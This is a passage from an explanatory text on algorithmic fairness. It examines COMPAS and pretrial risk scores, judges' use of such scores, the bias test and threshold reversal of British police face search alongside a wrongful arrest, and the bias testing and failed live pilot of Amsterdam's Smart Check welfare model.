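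Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues argued in 2017 that courts should apply a single threshold, detaining anyone whose estimated risk exceeds it, whatever their race. The reasoning is the same as for the baggage model, where the right threshold was c/(c + m). If the harm from a needless detention (c) and the harm from a missed crime (m) don't depend on the defendant's race, the threshold shouldn't either. Equalising false positive rates in Broward would generally mean jailing white defendants at risk levels where Black defendants go free. Many people would call that discrimination, and it could well be illegal.

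I find this argument hard to fault if the probabilities are right, but they are probabilities of arrest. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, then applying the same threshold to everyone's probability of arrest means applying different thresholds to their probability of committing a crime, depending on their race.

Others reject the choice of criterion altogether because they object to the decision that the score informs. HRDAG's *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* describes warnings from civil rights coalitions that poorly designed tools may build in racial disparities and lead to tighter restrictions on vulnerable people. A more basic complaint is that a risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, not whether bail would change it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates defendants into four groups: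 those who would not offend with or without cash bail, those who would offend either way, those whom cash bail would stop from offending, and those whom it would push into offending.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, estimated that bail decisions could deter only about 5% of arrested people in Dane County, Wisconsin, from misconduct. If that is right, equalising error rates mostly spreads a needless burden more evenly. Changing the rules on who can be jailed may help more. Nonprofit Quarterly describes a simulation in which judges considered jail only for people who were charged with violence or domestic violence and had moderate or high risk scores. Detention fell by 51%, and 13% of both Black and white defendants were detained. In another scenario from the same study, judges detained fewer people than they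 do now, but the racial gap widened, with 22% of Black and 10% of white defendants in jail.

However, courts still have to decide what to do with people charged with serious violence, and a judge without a score also makes predictions, which may be worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and different co-authors, in which an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, compared with the judges' actual decisions, while reducing racial disparities. Removing the score while judges still have to make the same decision could therefore leave defendants worse off.

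### Arrests, crimes and medical bills

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about whether COMPAS was fair, but both used new arrests as the outcome. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and the share that do depends partly on where the police spend their time. Suppose that 40% of the people in each of two groups commit a crime, and the police arrest 75% of the offenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 20%. A score that gave everyone their group's recorded rate would be perfectly calibrated for arrests. But a court that detained everyone scoring above 25% would detain the whole first group and nobody in the second, even though both groups offend at the same rate.

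Nobody knows how far this applies to Broward, because the crimes without arrests are missing from the data. The distortion is probably larger for drug possession than for murder, because police mostly find drug possession by looking for it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest trusting studies more when they measure outcomes that depend less on policing, such as failure to appear in court.

Broward mainly used COMPAS to decide whether to release people before trial, but the reoffending score predicts new offences over two years, and many of the cases would be over by then.

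In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues used a second measure, patients' health, to examine a model that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict medical costs as a stand-in for need. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so it would have passed Northpointe's kind of test. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this would raise Black patients' share of those automatically selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

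They could find the fault because they had diagnoses and test results as well as bills. Someone testing COMPAS has no comparable record of who actually committed crimes, so every table above could contain the same fault without the tester noticing.

### What judges did with the scores

A risk score, whether biased or fair, affects defendants only if it changes decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Most of the evidence concerns tools other than COMPAS.

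One of the larger changes was in Kentucky, where judges already had risk predictions when a new policy in June 2011 began recommending no cash bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cutoff. Albright attributes the increase to judges expecting less blame for a bad outcome if they followed official advice. But by the start of 2016, more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared, according to The Intercept (2020).

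In Virginia, judges used a risk score in sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the score changed individual sentences but did not detectably reduce incarceration or improve public safety. Judges departed from the recommendations systematically. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), reported that they followed recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was white. If judges had followed every recommendation, incarceration would have fallen, but young people would have received longer sentences because youth raises the predicted risk. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) takes this as evidence that a single proxy is poorly suited to sentencing, where judges have several aims.

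The best evidence comes from two trials, in Wisconsin and Utah, of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simpler score based on age and criminal history. Each trial randomly determined whether the judge saw the score and its recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports the Wisconsin decisions below, using interim data on 1,891 cases. The Wisconsin reoffending figures come from Griffin and colleagues. The Utah figures combine results that Imai and colleagues report for 9,855 cases.

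| | Wisconsin, no score | Wisconsin, with score | Utah, no score | Utah, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cash bail required | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| New criminal activity | 27% | 28% | 16% | 17% |

The follow-up periods differ, so the last row doesn't show that Utah's defendants were less dangerous. In both places, judges moved about six percentage points towards the recommendations. In Wisconsin the changes cancelled out. Utah's judges had been much harsher than the score, so more defendants there avoided cash bail. The small differences in new criminal activity could easily be due to chance. Whether Utah's result is an improvement depends on how much harm cash bail does. Imai and colleagues found that the case for showing judges the score generally gets stronger as that harm increases.

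The Wisconsin trial found no significant change in days spent in jail or in measures of racial fairness. Other studies suggest that racial gaps depend heavily on how judges use their discretion. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports that New York City's official assessment recommended unconditional release for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies from 2021 to 2023. Judges followed that advice about half the time for non-violent felonies and less than a third of the time for violent ones, and their overrides widened racial disparities.

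*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found that judges who usually followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did, with smaller racial gaps and no difference in reoffending. Evidence from the federal courts points in the same direction but is weaker. *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations* covered more than 650,000 cases from 2004 to 2024 and found that the racial gap in detention recommendations fell by 75%, with a lasting drop after courts fully adopted a risk tool in 2011. Other changes over those two decades may have contributed, and the study measured recommendations rather than judges' decisions.

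The evidence is mixed on whether judges should simply follow the score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked. In Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge made alone, with more cash bail for people who would not have reoffended.

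## British police face search: unequal error rates and a wrongful arrest

Testers of face recognition usually know who is in each photograph, so they can count the errors for each group directly, whereas nobody testing COMPAS could know who had really committed a crime. British police use face recognition to search the Police National Database, and in December 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published a test of the software. In the test, Black and Asian people were far more likely than white people to get a false match. Police leaders had known about the bias for more than a year. They had reduced it by making the software stricter, then reversed the change a month later because they were getting fewer leads.

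### How a search works

Each search starts with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, which often comes from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media. A trained operator submits this image, and the software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. Police forces and other agencies run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test.

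The software comes from the German company Cognitec. Programs of this kind turn each face into a list of numbers, and two photographs of the same person should give similar lists. The software scores each custody photograph for similarity to the probe image and returns a candidate list of the best matches, leaving out any that score below a threshold. Without a threshold, every search would return somebody, even if the person in the probe image had never been arrested.

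The operator then compares the faces by eye and passes any match they confirm to an investigating officer, who checks it again. Under Home Office rules, a match is intelligence rather than evidence, and officers must look for something else to support it before they act.

Testers measure a search system with two rates:

true positive identification rate (TPIR) = searches that return the right person ÷ searches for people who are in the database

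false positive identification rate (FPIR) = searches that return anybody ÷ searches for people who are not in the database

The TPIR is the sensitivity of the search. It depends on the threshold, the number of photographs in the database and the maximum length of the candidate list. The FPIR depends on the threshold and the size of the database, since a bigger database has more strangers who look like the person in the probe image. A search that returns 50 wrong faces counts once in the FPIR, the same as a search that returns one.

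### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, ran the test for the Home Office. It followed ISO/IEC 19795, an international standard for testing biometric systems, which covers how to measure and report error rates but sets no limits on them.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, plus some teenage police cadets. The volunteers posed for custody-style portraits and for less formal photographs indoors and outdoors, and took selfies. The laboratory added the portraits to a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white). It then ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's portrait in the database and 3,914 without it.

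With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. The results with a threshold were:

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
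| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, almost one in ten searches for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned somebody else. For Black men the rate was only 0.4%, so most of the difference between Black and white people at that threshold comes from women. Younger people also had more false positives than those over 41.

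Different base rates explained much of the gap in Broward County but can't explain these gaps, because the laboratory calculated each false positive rate only from searches for people who were not in the database. A better algorithm could in principle remove the gaps without making the search less fair by any other measure.

The Home Office says the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances". It also says that at the threshold police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.8 and below, so the limited circumstances seem to include the threshold police ordinarily use.

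The test photographs were much better than most images police work with. They had about 200 pixels between the eyes, and none came from CCTV. The laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality, so a threshold that works well for selfies may be wrong for a blurred frame from a shop camera. The 99% figure is probably too high for the same reason.

### Few volunteers and fewer errors

The group rates come from small numbers of people. The volunteers included 60 Black women, 51 Black men, 98 Asian people and 168 white people. If each volunteer accounted for about the same number of searches, the software returned a false positive in roughly 106 searches at a threshold of 0.8. About 58 of those searches were for Black women, 38 for Asian people, two for Black men and one for a white person.

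The laboratory reports a false positive rate of 0.04% for white volunteers, with a standard error of 0.04 points. We would expect a standard error equal to the mean if a single person accounted for every error. If two more white volunteers had each produced one false positive, the white rate would have roughly tripled, and the ratio between the Black and white rates would have fallen from about 140 to about 45. Claims that the software is 100 times worse for one group than another are therefore fragile.

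The existence of a gap is much more certain. For Black women, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 15%, well above any plausible rate for white people. That interval already allows for repeated errors on the same person. The standard error of 2.6 points is about twice what 586 independent searches would give, so some volunteers probably had a lookalike in the database who came up repeatedly.

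The test's rates and ratios do not apply directly to the Police National Database. That database holds about 100 times as many photographs as the test database, so a search at the same threshold should return more wrong people. Its demographic mix is also very different. If its custody photographs have the same mix as the arrest figures the laboratory cites, it holds about 190,000 photographs of Black women, six times as many as the test database, and about 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, so the larger database adds far more potential lookalikes for white men than for Black women. The true gap could therefore be much smaller than the test suggests, even though false positives are more common overall.

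The laboratory looked at part of this problem by asking who would appear at the top of the candidate list if the people in the probe images matched police arrest figures. It kept the balanced database and used a threshold of 0.7:

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
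| White women | 13% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 29% |

With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the false top candidates. The laboratory correctly concludes that whom police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. But the bias still has a large effect in this table, where Black women appear about nine times as often as their share of arrests would suggest, and white men less than half as often.

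### Three ways to count as equitable

The laboratory considers a system equitable if it meets any one of three conditions:

- The groups' results do not differ, for example because there are no false positives at all.
- The groups' results differ, but the difference is not statistically significant.
- The difference has no real consequences for the people concerned when police use the system.

The Cognitec software meets the condition of no difference in false positives at a threshold of 0.9. At 0.85 there were about eight false positives in the whole test, most of them for Black women, and the laboratory found that the variation was not statistically significant. But with so few errors, the test could easily miss a real difference. A significance test is a poor requirement by itself, because a developer can make it easier to pass by recruiting fewer volunteers.

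At 0.8 the software fails both conditions. It could then count as equitable only if the differences had no real consequences, which depends on whether operators and officers reject the incorrect matches. The laboratory left human checks out of its test, so its results can't show whether they do.

At the stricter threshold of 0.9, the software found 98% of Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of white ones and 87% of Black ones. The difference between Black and white volunteers is only just statistically significant (p = 0.033), and the laboratory did not correct for testing many differences at once. If the difference is real, police using that threshold would miss a somewhat larger share of Black suspects than of white ones. This could be unfair to victims whose attackers go unidentified, though it wouldn't put innocent people at risk of arrest.

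### The raised threshold and its reversal

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. They raised the threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. A month later they reversed the change. Liberty Investigates, a journalism unit based at the human rights group Liberty, reported these events on 10 December 2025 under the headline "UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology". The privacy campaigners Big Brother Watch cite the investigation in *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026).

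Police defend the reversal by arguing that forces had lost a useful way of finding suspects. A search that returns nobody gives an investigator nothing to check, while a wrong face does no harm if the operator rejects it. The Home Office similarly says that a trained user and an investigating officer have always had to check every possible match, and that police are confident these checks protect the public from the bias.

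Critics object that the police knowingly went back to a setting that put some groups at greater risk, relied on human checks that the test had not examined, and kept quiet about it. In *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy head of the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said the ICO had heard about the bias only the week before. The deputy head called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, even though it had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

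How much the police gave up under the stricter setting depends on how many of the lost leads were correct. The laboratory's rates allow a rough estimate. Suppose the threshold went from 0.8 to 0.9, and let m be the share of searches for people who are in the database. At 0.9 the software finds 91.9% of these people and returns no false positives, so

0.919m = 0.14, which gives m ≈ 0.15.

At a threshold of 0.8, the software would find almost all of these people. Of every 100 searches, 56 returned somebody, and about 15 of those would have included the right person. The other 41 would have returned only wrong faces. On 25,000 searches a month, the stricter threshold would then have removed around 10,200 lists of wrong people and lost about 270 correct leads.

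The real loss was probably larger, because CCTV images are worse than the test photographs and correct matches would more often score below 0.9. If the stricter threshold hid half of the correct matches, for example, m would be about 0.28, and police would have lost around 3,400 correct leads a month. Following up a sample of the searches that stopped returning anybody, to see which of the earlier candidates were correct, would show which estimate is closer. Without that check, it is hard to tell from the fall from 56% to 14% how many correct leads the police lost.

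On good photographs, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 cut false positives in the test from 2.7% to 0.2%, while the share of people found fell by less than two percentage points.

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer living in Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away by road. He had nothing to do with it, and police released him after some hours. A face search had matched the burglar's image with a custody photograph of Choudhury from a 2021 arrest that had not led to a charge.

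The algorithm returned the wrong man as a match. Choudhury has South Asian heritage, and in the laboratory's test, at a threshold of 0.8, Asian men had a false positive rate of 5.3% (standard error 2.2 points), while white men had no false positives. This makes it more likely that bias contributed to the false match, but one case can't establish that, because white men in such a large database must sometimes get false matches too. A higher threshold would have prevented the match only if his photograph scored below it.

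The photograph mattered just as much, because the search could not have returned him if the police had deleted it after deciding not to charge him, though it might have returned another innocent man. People without a conviction can ask a force to delete their custody photographs, but many don't know this. In *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, Wilding and Milmo report campaigners' claims that the databases hold photographs of hundreds of thousands of innocent people. All of them face a risk of false matches that people who have never been arrested don't.

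After the software suggested Choudhury, officers had to decide whether to arrest him. Thames Valley Police, the force investigating the burglary, said the officers relied on their own visual comparison of him with the man in the footage, so on this account the final mistake was theirs.

But that is not reassuring, because police had cited visual comparison as the safeguard against the bias. It is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The software picks out the most similar faces from 19 million, so any wrong candidate is likely to look a lot like the suspect. An operator and an investigator studying the same two pictures can easily make the same mistake, just as the baggage operator in the first example struggled with the same blurred images as the model. People also tend to be worse at telling apart strangers from ethnic groups other than their own. Evidence that doesn't depend on faces,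 such as where Choudhury had been on the day of the burglary, would have been a much better check.

### What the inspectors found

When it published the test, the Home Office asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use these searches. The inspectors reported in November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises their main findings. In some cases, officers relied too heavily on possible matches without enough other checks. Forces didn't always record their searches, so someone could become a suspect with no record of the reason. Forces also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.

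Two of these findings closely match the Choudhury case, which suggests that it was not just one bad decision. The missing records make it hard to say how common such cases are. UK police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% of them (about 216,000) returned at least one possible match. Estimating the risk would require knowing how many of those 216,000 searches led to an arrest, and how many of the arrests were of the wrong person.

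The 74% is also well above the 56% from before the 2024 threshold change. The two figures may cover different sets of searches, but the difference does not suggest that police had returned to the stricter setting.

The data protection regulator found similar weaknesses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, forces complied better with the rules on live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, than with those on retrospective searches. The regulator asked for clearer records, better training and senior oversight, and checks on accuracy and bias.

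Most people in Britain still seem to accept police use of face recognition. In Home Office research from 2025, cited by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 64% of the public supported it and 11% opposed it. On 4 November 2026 the government announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog, set out in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

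### Group differences in other algorithms

Unequal error rates had been a known problem with face software for years. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching two photographs of them, and a program can be good at one and bad at the other, although people often cite the study as a result about face recognition.

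In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-matching algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, and were generally highest for African and East Asian people. Rates of missed matches differed much less. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is part of the cause. An algorithm trained on few photographs of Black women may not learn which features distinguish them, and so may score two different women as highly similar.

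The gaps also varied a lot between algorithms, and some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives. This is good evidence that buyers can reduce the problem by choosing carefully, but high overall accuracy isn't enough by itself. According to a Federation of American Scientists figure cited by CaraComp, the best-performing system as of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high for women over 65 from West Africa as for men between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe. These categories come from NIST's continuing tests.

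The ratio compares two extremes, so it exaggerates the typical difference between groups. Both rates can also be very low. If the lower one were one in 10 million comparisons, the higher would be about one in 28,000. Even a low rate per comparison can matter in a search of millions of faces. At one in 28,000, a search through 190,000 photographs of similar people would return about seven false matches.

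### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, from the French company Idemia, for a new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with a similar method and set of photographs. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test reports that the algorithm can search accurately at settings where performance doesn't vary significantly between demographic groups.

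The summary gives no error rates, so this result is hard to compare with the Cognitec results. The Cognitec software also had settings with no significant variation in false positives, and police rejected a stricter setting because it returned too few matches. Comparing how many people each algorithm finds at its fairest setting, preferably on CCTV images, would be more useful. If Idemia's algorithm finds nearly everyone in that test, police would have much less reason to lower the threshold.

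In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational testing of the new algorithm early in 2026. It is unclear whether the new algorithm has since replaced Cognitec's in everyday searches. The inspectors found that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that police were still using Cognitec's algorithm for at least part of the period the inspectors examined.

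Switching algorithms also doesn't prevent another reversal. The Home Office says it will base the recommended settings on the laboratory's results and monitor fairness in use, but police can consider changing the settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy". The laboratory's findings apply only at the settings it tested, so lowering the threshold would first require rechecking the error rates.

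## Amsterdam's welfare check: a fairness test followed by a live trial

British police were already using their face-search software when the National Physical Laboratory tested it for bias. Amsterdam built a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate and tested it for bias before it could affect anyone. The city corrected the biases it found, then tested the model again in a live pilot, where different biases appeared. It took this much care largely because of a national scandal over childcare benefits.

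### The childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands can get a childcare allowance. The tax authority used to pay it out first and check later. From 2013 the authority used a risk model to score applications, and staff checked the ones with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found that the model's inputs included whether an applicant had Dutch nationality.

According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The repayments put families in debt and pushed some into poverty. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

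The debts were so large because, under the recovery rules, parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare bill lost the allowance for the whole year. Someone who had received €10,000 and couldn't document €500 of their own share might have to repay all €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

The rules probably account for most of the harm's size and the model for part of its unequal distribution, though the two are hard to separate. The model influenced who got checked, and the rules set the consequences of failing a check. Many families also came under suspicion without the model, because fraud teams stopped payments to all the clients of a suspect childminding agency at once. Under the same rules, the authority would still have ruined families with an unbiased model, though a different mix of them. If the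 rules had been mild, even a biased model would mostly have wasted people's time.

### How Smart Check scored applications

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening of welfare applications, in 2019. A caseworker reads every application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The model was meant to reduce the number of investigations and raise the share that find errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who gets too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million.

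Much of what outsiders know about the model comes from a joint investigation by Trouw, MIT Technology Review and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the investigation's method. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to the city. Officials ran them on the real data and returned totals for eight demographic splits. The journalists had to trust those totals. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

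Smart Check is an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each input. In its simplest form, it calculates the probability p that an application is worth investigating from

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅),

where b is a constant and each f is a curve fitted to one input. Anyone with the model can therefore see how much, say, the number of registered addresses added to a person's score. The 15 inputs also covered assets and past benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

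Employees reviewed each flagged application before it could be rejected. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether the application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether officials had judged a case "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. If officials had been quicker to suspect some groups, the model could learn the same bias.

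### Choosing what to equalise

Lighthouse Reports give these results for the first version of the model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

As with COMPAS, the model looks biased against different groups depending on the measure. Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged, but among flagged applicants, the flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch.

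The city chose to equalise the false positive share, shown in the second row, because it considered unnecessary investigations a burden that each group should carry equally. It rejected the measure in the last row as too narrowly concerned with the model's efficiency.

This is a sensible way to think about the harm, but it has a consequence that is easy to overlook. If a share p of a group really needs investigating, then

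false positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate.

The figures in the table imply that p was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, the same as the Dutch share, the model would have fully met the city's definition of fairness. But the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, so a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would have been almost a third more likely to be flagged.

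### The first test and the reweighting

The city ran the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. An unflagged application counted as correct if caseworkers had also seen no problem with it, so the test measured wrong flags better than missed errors.

In the May 2022 results, people without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. That month the city also published *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), which warns that bias often arises when a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check was biased on gender and nationality even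 though it used neither, presumably because other inputs were correlated with them.

The city also measured its own caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of the model's pattern.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. A standard formula gives each case the weight

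w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label),

where the label is whether the case was worth investigating. This is how it would work on 1,000 invented cases:

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 240 | 1.25 | 300 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 360 | 0.83 | 300 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 260 | 0.77 | 200 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 140 | 1.43 | 200 |

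Weighting changes the share of cases worth investigating from 40% to 50% for Western applicants and from 65% to 50% for non-Western applicants. An input that is merely more common among non-Western applicants then becomes less useful for predicting which cases are worth investigating. Amsterdam's weights shifted the shares in the same directions, though its exact formula may have differed. The developers needed to know people's nationalities to set the weights, even though the model never received nationality as an input.

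On the past data, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in the public register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

But the developers had corrected only for nationality. Men still got more wrong flags, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. The city hadn't looked at parents. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong also widened substantially. Lighthouse Reports compares this to whack-a-mole and writes that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. That goes further than the mathematics behind the COMPAS dispute, which rules out meeting every criterion at once but not improving on several. Non-Dutch applicants were at a disadvantage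 in three of the four rows of the table for the first version, and flagging fewer of them could narrow all three gaps.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also objected that equal results for migrants as a whole don't guarantee equal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in a particular neighbourhood. He said biases in such small groups are hard to detect.

### The live pilot

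The pilot ran until August 2023. Sources date its start anywhere from March to June. The model scored nearly 1,600 new applications, and its flags now had real consequences. Here is who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage:

| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First version, past applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted version, past applications | About equal | Men |
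| Reweighted version, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model was supposed to reduce investigations, but it increased them, and its flags were barely more likely to be right than those of caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports does not give the overall flag rate.

The city gives a more favourable account on Openresearch.amsterdam, where it shares its research. It says that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Part of this disagreement could come from what each side counted. For example, if caseworkers flagged 100 applications and were wrong about 50, while the model flagged 130 and was wrong about 60, the model's flags would be right more often, but it would also send more people to a needless investigation.

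The comparison with caseworkers is weak. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, which left no caseworker decisions from the same period to compare it with. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but that reviewer wouldn't have been an independent check if they could see the model's answer. The city could have avoided the problem by randomly assigning applications to the model or a caseworker, much as the bail trials in Wisconsin and Utah randomized which judges saw a score.

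The pilot was also small for measuring differences between groups. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, or 22% more women. The 95% confidence interval would run from women being 7% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to 62% more likely. More wrong flags overall would make the evidence stronger, but it is fair to call numbers like these "inconclusive". Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take about 6,400 applications. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing, which would have been roughly long enough if the pilot's 1,600 applications came in over three months.

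### Why the correction didn't carry over

The excess of flags is the easier failure to explain. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If the model's probabilities were right for a population in which half the cases were worth investigating, but the true share among live applicants was 7%, the odds implied by each score would be about 13 times too high. A score of 0.56 would then correspond to a real probability of only 9%. To flag only people with a real probability of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low, and notes that this would have been easy to fix.

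The low threshold doesn't obviously explain why the bias changed direction, though a higher one would have reduced wrong flags. One plausible cause is that the developers set the size of the correction using past cases. Suppose the original model wrongly flagged 18% of non-Dutch and 14% of Dutch applicants in those cases, and reweighting moved both rates to 16%. If the original model would have wrongly flagged 15% of each group in 2023, the same shift would produce rates of 13% for non-Dutch and 17% for Dutch applicants, a new bias against Dutch applicants.

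There are good reasons to expect such a change. The training data contained only people whom officials had chosen to investigate. Among ordinary applicants, traits such as having several addresses may be linked to errors differently. The earlier test also used applications from a period of Covid restrictions, and new kinds of patients had disrupted Michigan's sepsis alarm in a similar way.

The judgements behind the data may also have changed. A flag counted as wrong if staff decided that the application hadn't needed investigation. The pilot produced more wrong flags for women and Dutch people, the same pattern the city had found in its caseworkers' decisions. That could be a coincidence, or staff handling live cases may have cleared women and Dutch applicants more readily, in which case part of the measured bias came from them. With so few applications, some of the reversal may also be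 chance.

### Whether the city should have built it

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed in April 2024 not to extend or develop it further.

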